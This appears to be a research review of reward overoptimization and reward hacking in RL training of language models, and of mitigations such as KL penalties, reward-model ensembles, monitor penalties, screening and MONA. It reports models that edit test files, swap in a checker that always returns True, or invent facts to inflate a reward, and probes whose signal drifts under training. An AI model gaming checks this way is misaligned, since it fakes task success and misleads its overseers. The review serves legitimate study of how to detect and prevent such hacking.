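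The rule implies that a developer should let the KL grow to about log(pM). Stopping earlier wastes information in the data, and going further risks overoptimization. Adding data helps very little. Doubling the number of comparisons allows only about 0.7 nats more KL, and if every answer is relevant (p = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by less than 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score it reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers to choose from. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The log M curve fit slightly better than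 √log M when the labels were noisy, although √log M had a clearer advantage for two larger proxies when the labels were clean. The results show that the peak grows very slowly with data, but they are weaker evidence for the exact formula.

Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the wider range of prompts rather than the larger number of comparisons.

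The early rise in proportion to √KL found in 2022 still holds, and there is now an explanation for why the data limits it. But the new formula levels off where the 2022 curves turn down, so it describes the height of the peak but not the decline that follows. The experiments also involved no policy training, only best-of-n and a method that reweights answers the starting policy has already written.

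Researchers testing a mitigation should train the reward models in every condition on the same preference comparisons. Otherwise, a new kind of reward model could reach a higher gold score because it was trained on more data, even if its design made no difference.

### An early test of the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues also tested the usual KL penalty. They trained policies with different penalty strengths, holding proxy size fixed, and recorded both scores. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, so it widened the gap between them.

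The penalty did limit how far the policy moved. The gold score leveled off earlier, much as it would if the researchers had stopped an unpenalized run at the same distance. They compared the runs at equal KL, which matters because a comparison of only the final models could have made the penalty look better than it was. A penalized run could have had the higher gold score just because it stopped before the decline. An unmitigated run that stops early is an easy alternative to many mitigations, so it makes a useful extra baseline.

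Gao and colleagues caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. They mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, and they didn't know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. So their test is a good example of how to evaluate a penalty but fairly weak evidence about KL penalties in general.

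Comparing policies at equal KL is also fair only within one optimization method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach similar scores. Some changes to a policy increase the KL without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior a lot. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

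They also used their formula to predict the effect of a different remedy, collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model during training. If α and β stay the same and the stages' distances sum to d, splitting the training into k equal stages, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. They didn't test this prediction and expected the formula to fail when the stages are too short.

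### Ensembles of reward models

A year later, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used the same design to test a mitigation that changes the reward itself. They trained five proxies on identical data with different seeds and combined their scores in three ways:

- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores ("worst-case")
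- the mean minus λ times the variance of the five scores ("uncertainty-weighted")

Suppose four of the proxies score an answer 1, but the fifth has a flaw and scores it 6. The mean is 2, the lowest score is 1, and the variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 the uncertainty-weighted score is 0. If all five proxies score another answer 1.5, the first answer has the higher mean, but the second scores higher under the two cautious methods. None of the methods helps if all five proxies have the same flaw.

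Coste and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, main proxies with 44 million, and a gold model with 7 billion. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among people. The noise also made overoptimization easier to study, since they had found it hard to observe in best-of-n without noise, even with 12,500 answers per prompt.

With best-of-n, the ensembles improved the final gold score over the single-proxy average by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimization, but the mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy. These percentages depend on where the gold model's scale has its zero point, so the win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the uncertainty-weighted ensemble's answer higher than a single proxy's answer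 on about 58% of prompts. The mean's win rate was almost the same, even though it overoptimized.

Under PPO, the cautious ensemble methods reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. This comparison is better evidence for ensembles than the win rates, because it shows that a stronger penalty alone wasn't an adequate substitute.

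The main PPO comparison averages three seeds. The other PPO plots use one seed for each policy run, which the researchers justify by the low variance they observed. The proxies varied more, even though they differed only in their seeds. Some led to overoptimization in best-of-n and others didn't, and the proxy that fitted held-out comparisons worst didn't lead to it.

Coste and colleagues used the gold score to choose each method's KL penalty for their main PPO results, so it wasn't fully held out, a weakness Laidlaw and colleagues' tests share. Choosing the penalties this way probably didn't affect the ranking, since the cautious methods matched or beat the average single proxy at every penalty strength. Most reasonable values of λ also worked well.

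### Keeping the policy near the reward model's data

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the initial policy, but the proxy may be reliable for some outputs far from that policy and unreliable for some close to it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore penalizes text unlike the reward model's training data.

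Developers normally turn a language model into a reward model by replacing the part that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Dai and colleagues keep this part and train it on the answers in the reward model's dataset. The same model can then score an answer and estimate how likely each token in the answer would be in that dataset. A token with an estimated probability below about 1 in 10,000 counts as unsupported. Their method, BSPO, changes how PPO trains its second model, which estimates rewards. BSPO sets the target for that estimate to a very low value after an unsupported token and leaves the target unchanged after other tokens. The policy therefore learns to avoid unsupported tokens.

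They first tested whether unsupported tokens mark the answers that the proxy misjudges. They collected answers from ordinary PPO training and paired each with the starting policy's answer to the same prompt. Across three repeats, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of pairs when the new answers contained only supported tokens. When the new answers contained unsupported tokens, agreement fell to 58% to 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The share of such answers also grew during training.

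The main experiment compared BSPO with five other methods, using an 8-billion-parameter gold model based on Llama 3 and proxies of three sizes. BSPO reached the highest gold score with each proxy, and its gold score kept rising with the proxy score. Most of the other methods overoptimized, including ensembles of four proxies. BSPO also avoided overoptimization at larger KL distances than a KL penalty could, which supports the idea that distance from the starting policy is the wrong thing to limit.

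One competing method was designed to hold the proxy score just below the level at which the gold score had started to fall in earlier runs. The proxy score stayed near that limit, but the gold score kept changing. Holding the proxy score steady therefore doesn't guarantee constant quality, even when researchers have used the gold model to choose the limit.

### When the gold model is wrong

All of these results measure agreement with the gold model, which is itself a learned model with errors. For example, when Gao and colleagues chose the best of 30,000 answers to the sponge riddle, the winner was a convoluted sentence about potholes. The gold model gave it 0.55, more than the 0.48 it gave the correct answer, "A sponge".

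Sample answers from Coste and colleagues' most successful policies show a similar weakness. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained with the worst-case ensemble gives the distance to Seattle–Tacoma as about 43 miles, while the one trained with the uncertainty-weighted ensemble gives it as 70. Both answers are more readable than the single-proxy policy's, which repeatedly describes the airport as a major hub. But the two distances can't both be right, so a policy with a high average gold score can still give inaccurate answers.

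Such errors are especially misleading when the proxy shares them. If both models overrate long answers, a policy that learns to write longer answers will raise both scores, and the simulation will count the change as a true gain. The two models are often similar. In the 2022 experiments, the proxies and the policy all used the GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues list substantial correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used even more similar models. They built ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model and the same comparisons, changing only the share of flipped labels, and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. Aouad and colleagues used a Llama-based gold model and Qwen proxies, which avoids using one model family for both but doesn't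 ensure that their errors are independent.

The proxies in Wen and colleagues' experiments had much in common but could still lead to quite different results. The researchers divided the gold gain from optimizing a proxy by the gain from optimizing the gold model directly. Direct optimization serves much like a loophole-free baseline here. A proxy's accuracy on a standard set of comparisons had a rank correlation with this ratio of 0.75 for best-of-n but only 0.61 for PPO, and proxies of similar accuracy sometimes had very different ratios. So even when a mitigation improves a reward model's accuracy, evaluators still need to test it by optimizing a policy against that model.

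The simulation also leaves out the difference between what people label as better and what they actually want, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. A person may prefer an answer that only looks correct, and a gold model trained on such labels will tend to score that answer highly too. They also didn't expect their policies to be able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warn that their formulas may fail for more capable policies. If a mitigation fails to raise the gold score, there is good reason to doubt it, because the gold model's scoring is unusually consistent. A higher gold score is weaker evidence that the mitigation works, since the gold model may reward the same exploits as the proxy.

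Dai and colleagues tried once to check their method outside the simulation. They trained a reward model on an existing preference dataset instead of gold labels, optimized policies against it, and had GPT-4o compare each policy's answers with those of the starting policy. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the optimized policy's answers.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
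| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Worst-case ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The proxy reward rose throughout for all three methods, but only BSPO continued to improve according to GPT-4o. The paper describes these results as "human evaluation", although GPT-4o compared the answers instead of people. If the test used 250 prompts, for example, each win rate would have a standard error of about 3 points, so PPO's decline could easily be noise, but BSPO's final lead over the starting policy could not. The check is still useful because GPT-4o neither labeled the proxy's data in the simulation nor served as its gold model, though it replaces one model's judgment with another's.

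## Small environments in which the true reward is exact

A gold reward model can share the proxy's errors, and GPT-4o makes errors of its own. Researchers can avoid both problems with a task where a short program can check whether an answer is right. The true reward then has practically no errors for a model to exploit, and measuring it on every answer takes almost no compute. It is hard to find such a task that also has a realistic loophole.

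Khalifa and colleagues explain why most tasks are unsuitable for this kind of evaluation. In ordinary mathematics training, the proxy compares the model's final answer with the known one. This check is so close to the true objective that it leaves nothing to exploit. Coding agents at large AI companies do find loopholes, but judging their work is expensive and partly subjective, and outsiders can't study the training. Researchers can also plant an artificial flaw or tell a model to cheat, but then it is unclear whether the results apply to hacking that arises on its own.

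Problem difficulty also affects how often models learn to hack. When Wong and colleagues trained their model on harder LeetCode problems, which it solved about 20% of the time before training, every unmitigated run learned to hack. On an easier set that it solved 49% of the time, only 60% of runs did. A test of a mitigation therefore needs problems hard enough that unmitigated runs are likely to hack, but easy enough that the model can still learn to solve them honestly.

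Training in these environments also takes little compute. A run in the coding environment takes 8 to 12 hours on one high-end GPU, so Wong and colleagues could repeat each condition ten times in their later experiments.

### An arithmetic puzzle with an editable test

Countdown-Code is based on a number game. The player gets a few numbers and a target, and must reach the target using each number exactly once. For example, if the numbers are 6, 10, 83 and 96 and the target is 57, one solution is 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10.

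The model receives the puzzle as two Python files. `solution.py` lists the numbers and the target and has a blank for the expression, while `test.py` contains a function that checks it. The model must return both files, so it can edit either one. The two rewards are

proxy reward = 1 if the returned `test.py` accepts the returned solution, otherwise 0

true reward = 1 if the expression reaches the original target using each original number once, otherwise 0

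Two of the trained models failed to solve the puzzle above and cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-3B changed the target to 175, the value of 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. Qwen2.5-7B replaced the checking function with one that always returns "True".

The larger model learned its hack from the data used to fine-tune it before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues followed the common practice of fine-tuning on worked solutions from a stronger model. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the proxy. These included some in which o4-mini had edited the test when it got stuck, which made up about 1.2% of the data, or fewer than 200 examples.

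After fine-tuning the model, the researchers trained it with GRPO on 4,000 new puzzles, using the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting. Qwen2.5-7B had not learned to hack when they trained it with reinforcement learning alone. With fine-tuning first, its hacking rate rose during reinforcement learning from near zero to 96% when it always chose its most likely output, and to 85% with ordinary random sampling.

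### Stopping the model from cheating

Qwen2.5-7B was the most susceptible model, so Khalifa and colleagues tested their mitigations on it. Besides the warnings and penalties, they tried inoculation prompting, which tells the model about the loophole during training and invites it to cheat, in the hope that it will learn to cheat only when asked. They removed this instruction for testing. They also tried deleting the hacked examples from the fine-tuning data and then running the same reinforcement learning with no other mitigation.

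All of these brought hacking below 20%, but they had very different effects on the true reward.

| Mitigation | True reward | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Strict warning in the prompt | Fell to zero | A description of the forbidden behavior |
| Milder warning | Settled near 40% | A description of the forbidden behavior |
| Inoculation prompting | Fell early, then partly recovered | A description of the loophole |
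| Penalty for hacks | Recovered and kept improving | Which answers tampered with the files, throughout training |
| Filtered fine-tuning data | About 78% | Which fine-tuning examples were truly correct, checked once |

With the strict warning, fewer than 20% of answers were hacks and none were correct, so more than 80% must have failed even the proxy. Khalifa and colleagues don't explain why a warning would have this effect. The strict warning is that any attempt to bypass the checks will invalidate the solution, while the milder one is only a request to leave the test alone and fill in the expression.

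With inoculation prompting, the model cheated almost every time while the instruction was in place, and its hacking rate was low only after the researchers removed the instruction.

Filtering gave the highest true reward, and hacking stayed near zero throughout. It requires an exact correctness check, but only once and on a fixed set of examples. The filtering has to be thorough, since 1.2% of the examples was enough to cause hacking. It keeps a model from learning to hack from those examples, but may do little for a model that finds the loophole unaided, as Qwen2.5-3B did when it learned to change the target without any fine-tuning.

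A penalty requires information about whether the model is hacking throughout training. Comparing files provides that information here only because the model can't hack without editing a file, and few real tasks offer such a reliable sign of cheating.

Khalifa and colleagues report no repeated runs, seeds or error bars for these results. The difference between a true reward of zero and one that keeps improving is probably too large to be due to chance, at least for this model. But a second run might well change the order of the milder warning and inoculation prompting, or of penalties and filtering. The comparison also has no baseline trained without the loophole, so although filtering's 78% is the best result among the mitigations, it's hard to say how much more the model could have learned.

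### How large a penalty has to be

Khalifa and colleagues found that larger penalties suppressed hacking better, and the GRPO formula may explain why. With a penalty of p, a hack earns 1 − p, which is more than the zero that an honest failure earns. Because GRPO compares each reward with the group average, the penalty discourages a hack only if the group's average reward is above 1 − p.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a puzzle, one a hack and seven honest attempts. With a penalty of 0.25, the hack's reward is 0.75. If five of the honest attempts succeed, the average reward of the eight answers is 0.72, so training still encourages the hack. Training discourages the hack only if at least six honest attempts succeed, or at least two if the penalty is 0.75.

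If no honest attempt in the group succeeds, even the larger penalty has no effect. The hack is then the only answer with any reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation gives it the same advantage whether it earned 1 or 0.25. Partial penalties should therefore work best on problems the model can often solve honestly, but the incentive to hack is presumably greatest on problems it rarely solves that way.

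A penalty of 1 removes this weakness because a hack then earns the same as a failure. Khalifa and colleagues point out that this amounts to training on the true reward, which they try to avoid because, outside a toy environment, it would require an exact check of every answer.

### Penalties and screening in the coding environment

Wong and colleagues use a full penalty of this kind. In their coding environment, a successful hack earns a reward of 3.5, with 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. The penalty subtracts the 3, which leaves the hack with the same reward as an honest failure.

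They compare penalties with screening, which drops flagged answers from the group before the algorithm calculates the advantages, so a screened answer is neither encouraged nor discouraged. The advantages below are for a group of sixteen answers, of which one is correct, five are hacks and ten are honest failures that compile, with a monitor that makes no mistakes.

| | Correct answer | Each hack | Each honest failure |
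|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Penalty | +3.87 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| Screening | +3.16 | 0 | −0.32 |

Without a mitigation, the update reinforces hacking five times for each time it reinforces solving the problem. Both mitigations distinguish the correct answer from the hacks, but only the penalty makes the hacks less likely.

The team's first results from this environment, published in December 2025, came from three training runs of 200 steps for each condition. The team measured hacking on new problems with the loophole open and performance with it closed. For the hacking test, they also renamed the test function, for example to `verify_answer()`, so that a model wouldn't be counted as hacking just because it repeated `run_tests()` from training.

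Before training, Qwen3-4B tried to replace the test function in only 0.09% of answers. At 256 answers per training step, that is about one attempt every four or five steps, yet it was enough for training to establish the behavior within 80 to 100 steps. Because such low rates are easy to mistake for zero, *SimHack* estimates them by sampling 1,024 answers to each problem before training.

After unmitigated training, the models hacked in 79% of their answers, and in another 14% they solved the problem but also replaced the test function. The rate in the loophole-free baseline was about 0%, so the models were not simply misreading the prompt.

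With a perfect monitor, hacking averaged about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. Some hacking developed under screening even though no hack ever contributed to an update, probably because some correct answers also replaced the test function. Screening leaves those answers in, so training rewards them and makes the model more likely to replace the function. When the model does this on a problem it fails to solve, the result is a hack. A penalty counters this by discouraging wrong answers that replace the function.

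When the monitors made mistakes, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties at the same monitor accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3 points). Penalizing an honest answer by mistake teaches the model to avoid good code, whereas screening it out only wastes that answer. But penalties were better at preventing hacking, and they could work even with an inaccurate monitor. There was no statistically significant link between a monitor's accuracy and the amount of hacking. Penalties based on a classifier that was right only 80% of the time kept hacking at 0%, but flipping a tenth of the perfect monitor's labels raised average hacking under a penalty to 15%. In that case, a hack that escapes detection one time in ten earns 0.8 on average, which is more than an honest failure earns.

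Inoculation prompting worked less well than in Countdown-Code. Its protection was incomplete, and the prompt that protected best also reduced performance the most. Protection also varied a lot between runs, which makes the single inoculation result in Countdown-Code harder to trust.

### When a mitigated model beats the baseline

With the perfect monitor, both penalties and screening led to better programming than the loophole-free baseline, which the researchers had not expected. They suggested that the baseline models might also be writing fake test functions, under names nobody was looking for, or that hacking might go along with poor reasoning in general.

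Neither idea fully accounts for the result with penalties. When the monitor is perfect and the penalty cancels the whole reward for passing, the training reward becomes

reward = 0.5 × [the code compiles] + 3 × [it passes the real tests]

This is also the reward in the loophole-free baseline, so the two conditions give the same reward to almost every possible answer, including one with a fake test function. The remaining differences are the prompt, which mentions `run_tests()` only when the loophole is present, and random variation between training runs.

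Chance seems a plausible explanation for the difference. The difference was statistically significant at the 1% level, but the test compared scores on the same problems after averaging over the three runs. That result shows that these particular models differed, but not that three new runs would differ in the same direction.

The equation also limits what we can conclude from the perfect monitor, because the true reward is no longer held out, as with the penalty in Countdown-Code. The result shows that a penalty can preserve learning when detection is perfect, but a developer with a perfect detector could have fixed the reward instead.

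### Results from longer training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a conference paper, uses the coding and medical environments. Its best interventions performed about as well as training without loopholes, with no significant increase in hacking.

Wong and colleagues were more cautious in their November 2026 paper, concluding that no method fully removed hacking without some loss of performance. They trained for twice as long in the coding environment and used ten seeds. In most runs with a straightforward penalty, the model still learned to hack. Performance ended slightly above the untrained model's when the monitor was a language-model judge, and slightly below it when the monitor was a classifier applied to the model's internal activations. The team had built its first monitors with examples or descriptions of this particular loophole. Most of the later ones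 were more realistic because they had to detect cheating from more general information.

The medical environment is nearly an exception to their conclusion, because the best judge-based penalty there reduced hacking to the loophole-free level with no measured loss of performance.

A third environment shows how quickly the picture gets murkier without an exact true reward. The model writes a one-paragraph biography of a famous person, and language models score the result between 0 and 1 on three measures:

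- detail, which is the number of factual claims divided by 15
- correctness, which is the share of those claims that a Wikipedia extract supports
- writing quality

The training reward counts detail twice, which is the loophole. The researchers measure performance by weighting all three equally and subtracting a small penalty for overly simple writing.

| | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
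| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Loophole-free baseline | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Unmitigated | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Best judge-based penalty | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The unmitigated model makes about fourteen claims per paragraph, and the extract supports only one or two of them. Yet its three scores add up to 1.46, compared with 1.40 for the loophole-free baseline, so it is better at writing biographies by the researchers' own performance measure, even though it invents facts. The researchers recognize this problem and report the three scores separately.

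The separate scores also reveal more about the mitigation. The best penalty fully suppressed hacking and kept writing quality at the baseline level. But correctness rose only from 0.23 to 0.32, while loophole-free training raised it to 0.49. The model had stopped inventing facts on a large scale, but its correctness improved only about a third as much as it did with loophole-free training.

### Approving each move

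In these environments, the model carries out the whole hack in one answer. An agent that takes many steps can also hack gradually, through steps that each look harmless. *MONA* (2025) proposes myopic optimization with non-myopic approval to mitigate this kind of hacking.

The Camera Dropbox test environment is a small grid on which an agent moves boxes in view of a camera. The designers want the agent to deliver a single box, but it can block the camera with another box and then score twice. Blocking the camera brings no reward by itself, and the extra reward comes only several moves later.

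Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a move with the rewards that follow it, so the moves that block the camera get credit for the second score. MONA cuts this link by training the agent to look only a short way ahead, often just one move. On its own, that would also prevent the agent from learning useful plans, so an overseer adds its own estimate of how much each move improves the agent's prospects:

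reward for a move = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The agent can then learn to make a long delivery one approved move at a time. It has no incentive to learn a scheme that the overseer doesn't recognize as useful, because the eventual reward never counts towards the earlier moves.

*MONA* describes its method as exchanging multi-step hacking for single-step hacking, which should be easier to deal with. The method would therefore not protect against a single-step hack such as a fake `run_tests()` function. It also depends heavily on the overseer. If approval depends too closely on the results the agent achieves, the agent again has an incentive to produce those results by any means, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

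### An agent that neither hacks nor works

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested what happens when the overseer is imperfect. The original experiments calculated approval exactly from full knowledge of the environment. Heath replaced this with two simple classifiers trained on examples of the agent's moves. One estimates the chance that a move belongs to intended behavior, the other that it belongs to a hack, and the approval is the first estimate minus the second.

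| | Hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the figures for ordinary training and exact approval from data the original researchers released, and did not repeat those training runs. The figures are strong evidence that MONA works in this environment when the overseer is right. But exact approval, much like the perfect monitor in the coding environment, builds knowledge of the intended behavior into training.

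Learned approval did just as well when judged by hacking alone. But the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of attempts and, by subtraction, failed at the task in about 88%. This was the best result from a range of settings, mostly with one run each, so a typical run was probably worse.

Heath attributes the result mainly to insufficient training. This run lasted 1,536 steps, roughly 650 times fewer than the million or so in the original runs. The hack requires blocking the camera and then delivering two boxes, so an agent that can rarely deliver one has little chance of discovering it, whatever the overseer approves of. Heath also considers that the classifiers may have been too crude to teach the agent anything coherent. Under either explanation, the absence of hacking is not evidence that learned approval is safe.

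The strict warning in Countdown-Code also led to little hacking and little useful work. This result is easy to produce because hacking usually starts out rare in these environments. Qwen3-4B almost never replaced the test function before training, and the fine-tuned models in Countdown-Code started with hacking rates near zero. Anything that stops a model from learning, including a broken training setup, will keep the rate low. A low hacking rate is evidence for a mitigation only if the model has also learned about as much as it would have without the loophole.

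A useful check on Heath's experiment would be to run ordinary training for the same 1,536 steps. If that agent didn't hack either, the absence of hacking would be due to the length of training rather than to learned approval. Running learned approval for a million steps would be more informative, because the agent would then learn either to deliver its box or to block the camera.

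## How many training runs a claim needs

Training is random, so the same setup may produce almost no hacking with one seed and a great deal with another. *Steering RL Training*, the December 2025 study of the coding environment, used three seeds for each condition. Hacking averaged 15% after training with a penalty from a monitor that was right 90% of the time, but only one of the three runs had learned to hack. If the other two stayed near zero, that run hacked in about 45% of its answers, and the 15% average isn't close to the rate in any of the three runs.

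In most of the study's mitigated runs, hacking either stayed close to zero or rose to between 40% and 60%. The researchers concluded that a single run would often have misled them.

### Why runs split

When training reinforces a hack, the model produces more hacks, which training can then reinforce. The untrained Qwen3-4B attempts the hack only about once every four or five steps, so this loop starts partly by chance. With an imperfect monitor, which of the first few hacks go unpunished also depends on chance.

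This happened in the run where hacking broke out under the 90% monitor. Around step 50, a few hacks escaped and pushed the average reward for hacks above the average for all answers. If a batch contains three hacks, there is a 73% chance that the monitor catches them all, and each then earns only the basic half point. In the other 27% of cases, at least one escapes and the three earn an average of 1.5 or more. By about step 100, roughly 50 of the 256 answers in a batch were hacks. With that many, chance mattered less, and hacks earned 0.8 on average.

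Whether 0.8 is enough to sustain hacking depends on how often the model can solve the problems honestly. The monitor also penalizes a tenth of honest answers by mistake, which costs them 0.3 points on average. If the model solves a share s of the problems, an honest attempt earns

0.5 + 3s − 0.3 = 0.2 + 3s

An honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.8 when the success rate s is 20%, which is roughly Qwen3-4B's rate on these problems before training. At that rate, hacks and honest attempts earn about the same. Wong and colleagues calculate that an honest attempt earns about 1.25 once the success rate reaches 35%. Hacking therefore becomes the worse strategy if the model improves at programming early in a run, but if several early hacks escape detection, training may reinforce hacking before that happens. The calculation is simplified, because GRPO compares answers to the same problem,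 and hacking still earns more on problems the model rarely solves.

Runs can also split into those that hack and those that don't without any monitor. On the easier problem set in the 2026 experiments, six of ten unmitigated runs learned to hack. Extending all ten from 400 to 800 training steps barely changed the hacking rates, so the four clean runs were not just slow to find the loophole.

### What three or ten runs can rule out

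When runs split, the most useful quantity is the breakout rate, the share of seeds for which training ends in hacking. If the breakout rate is b, the chance that n runs all stay clean is (1 − b)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest breakout rate that n clean runs leave plausible:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs, with no breakouts | Breakout rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
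| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

These are one-sided 95% bounds. Three clean runs are therefore compatible with a mitigation that fails more often than it works.

To compare a mitigation with unmitigated training, we can use Fisher's exact test. It gives the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if runs in both conditions were equally likely to hack. Suppose all three unmitigated runs hack and none of the three mitigated runs do. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs hack, and two of them are this uneven, so the two-sided p-value is 0.10. This is the most extreme result possible, so an experiment with three runs per condition can't reach the usual 5% threshold on this test. With four runs per condition, an equally complete split gives a p-value of 0.03.

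Ten runs per condition can detect smaller differences than fewer runs can, but the differences must still be large. If all ten unmitigated runs hack, at least five of the ten mitigated runs must stay clean for the p-value to fall below 0.05. All ten unmitigated runs hacked on the hard problems and six did on the easier ones, a difference with a p-value of 0.09. Wong and colleagues have other evidence that easier problems help, since hacking also became less frequent in monitored runs and started about 70 steps later on average.

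Extra unmitigated runs are worth doing because they serve as a baseline for every mitigation. If ten unmitigated runs hack and three mitigated runs stay clean, the p-value is 0.0035. This is strong evidence that the mitigation has an effect, but its breakout rate could still be as high as 63%. Showing that the rate is below 10% would take 29 clean runs, or 46 runs if one of them breaks out. At 8 to 12 GPU-hours per run, 29 runs take about 230 to 350 GPU-hours, which is practical for a small model like this one but not for a large one.

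The same test weakens one of the 2025 conclusions. The researchers reported that penalties prevented hacking better than screening did, partly because hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. There were fifteen runs of each kind (five monitor settings with three seeds each), which gives a p-value of 0.33 for the difference. Penalties may well be better, but these counts don't establish it.

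### From three seeds to ten

In the November 2026 experiments, Wong and colleagues trained ten runs per condition and measured success in two main ways. The first is the share of runs that fail, either because hacks outnumber correct answers during training or because correctness falls below half the untrained model's rate. The second is how well the trained model performs with the loophole closed.

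The second way of failing matters because some models avoided the monitor by giving up on the task. Of the paper's 670 training runs, 12 collapsed, ten of them with a monitor. Some models learned to answer with a program that only printed "Hello, world!", or with blank space. Counting only hacks would have recorded these runs as successes. Collapse was most common, at four in ten runs, under the strongest penalty, which grew with the monitor's score and had twice the usual weight.

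With simple penalties, most of the coding runs still produced reward hacking, whether the monitor was a language-model judge or a probe (a classifier that reads the model's internal activations). In 2025, none of the three runs with a probe penalty had produced it. The team had changed much more than the number of seeds since then, so the difference doesn't show that the 2025 result was luck from using only three seeds.

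| | *Steering RL Training* | Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per condition | 3 | 10 |
| Training steps | 200 | 400 |
| Probe's training data | Hacked and honest answers to coding problems with loopholes | Examples of deception and sycophancy from other settings |
| Type of probe | Logistic regression | Small neural network with attention |
| Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5, with a prompt that describes overwriting the tests | Qwen3 235B, with a general description of reward hacking |
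| Runs hacked under a probe penalty | None of 3 | Most |

The probe's training data is probably the main reason for the different result. Before training, the 2025 probe scored a random hack above a random honest answer 99% of the time, compared with 84% for the 2026 probe, though the two were tested on different answers. Luck is a less likely reason, because if the 2025 setup had a breakout rate of 60%, all three runs would stay clean only about 6% of the time. The longer training doesn't seem to be the main reason either, because hacking took over within the first 200 steps of the 2026 probe runs.

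Wong and colleagues also tested a probe trained on examples of the actual loophole, as in 2025, and it again suppressed hacking over 400 steps with ten seeds. But this test was easier in two ways. According to the paper's appendix, these runs used medium-difficulty problems, 38% of which the model could already solve. Some of those problems had also been used to train the probe.

Screening with a perfect monitor is easier to compare across the two studies because the monitor had the true labels in both. In 2025, hacking averaged 0.9% over three runs, so no run can have exceeded 2.7%. In 2026, hacking broke out in four of ten runs. If the true breakout rate is 40%, there is about a 22% chance that hacking won't break out in any of three runs, so the earlier result could easily have been luck. But longer training may have mattered too, as the 2025 researchers had already noticed hacking rising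 slowly in the screening runs.

### Old seeds and new seeds

The probe trained on the actual loophole also shows why researchers should test a monitor on new seeds. Wong and colleagues trained it on answers from three unmitigated runs and used it as a penalty in ten new runs. Three of the new runs reused the unmitigated runs' seeds, and seven used different ones.

The probe suppressed hacking in every run with the old seeds, and it did so with the new seeds as well. But the models' internal activations changed in very different ways. The researchers measured this change as representation drift, which is the probe's score for an answer using the trained model's activations minus its score for the same answer using the original model's. A negative value means that training made the probe rate the answer as less like hacking.

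| | Average drift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loophole-specific probe, old seeds | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Loophole-specific probe, new seeds | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |
| Probe trained on other data | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |

The models showed no sign of learning to evade the probe when trained with the original three seeds, which had also produced the probe's training data. Testing a monitor on such seeds is a bit like testing a model on its training questions. With new seeds, the drift was at least as large as with the less specific probe, even though hacking stayed low. If the researchers had reused only the original seeds, they would have concluded that this probe was immune to evasion.

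### Counting problems or counting runs

*Steering RL Training* marks many differences between conditions as statistically significant. For each of 113 test problems, the researchers averaged 30 answers, ten from each of the three trained models, then ran a paired t-test across the problems. A significant result supports a claim about how these models would do on new problems of the same kind, but not about how new training runs would turn out.

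With hacking, the data can strongly support one claim and give no support to the other. In the condition with the 90% monitor, the one run that hacked would raise the average hacking rate on most of the 113 problems. A t-test across problems would then show a highly significant increase over the loophole-free baseline. But only one of three runs hacked with the monitor, compared with none of three in the baseline, and Fisher's test on those counts gives a p-value of 1.

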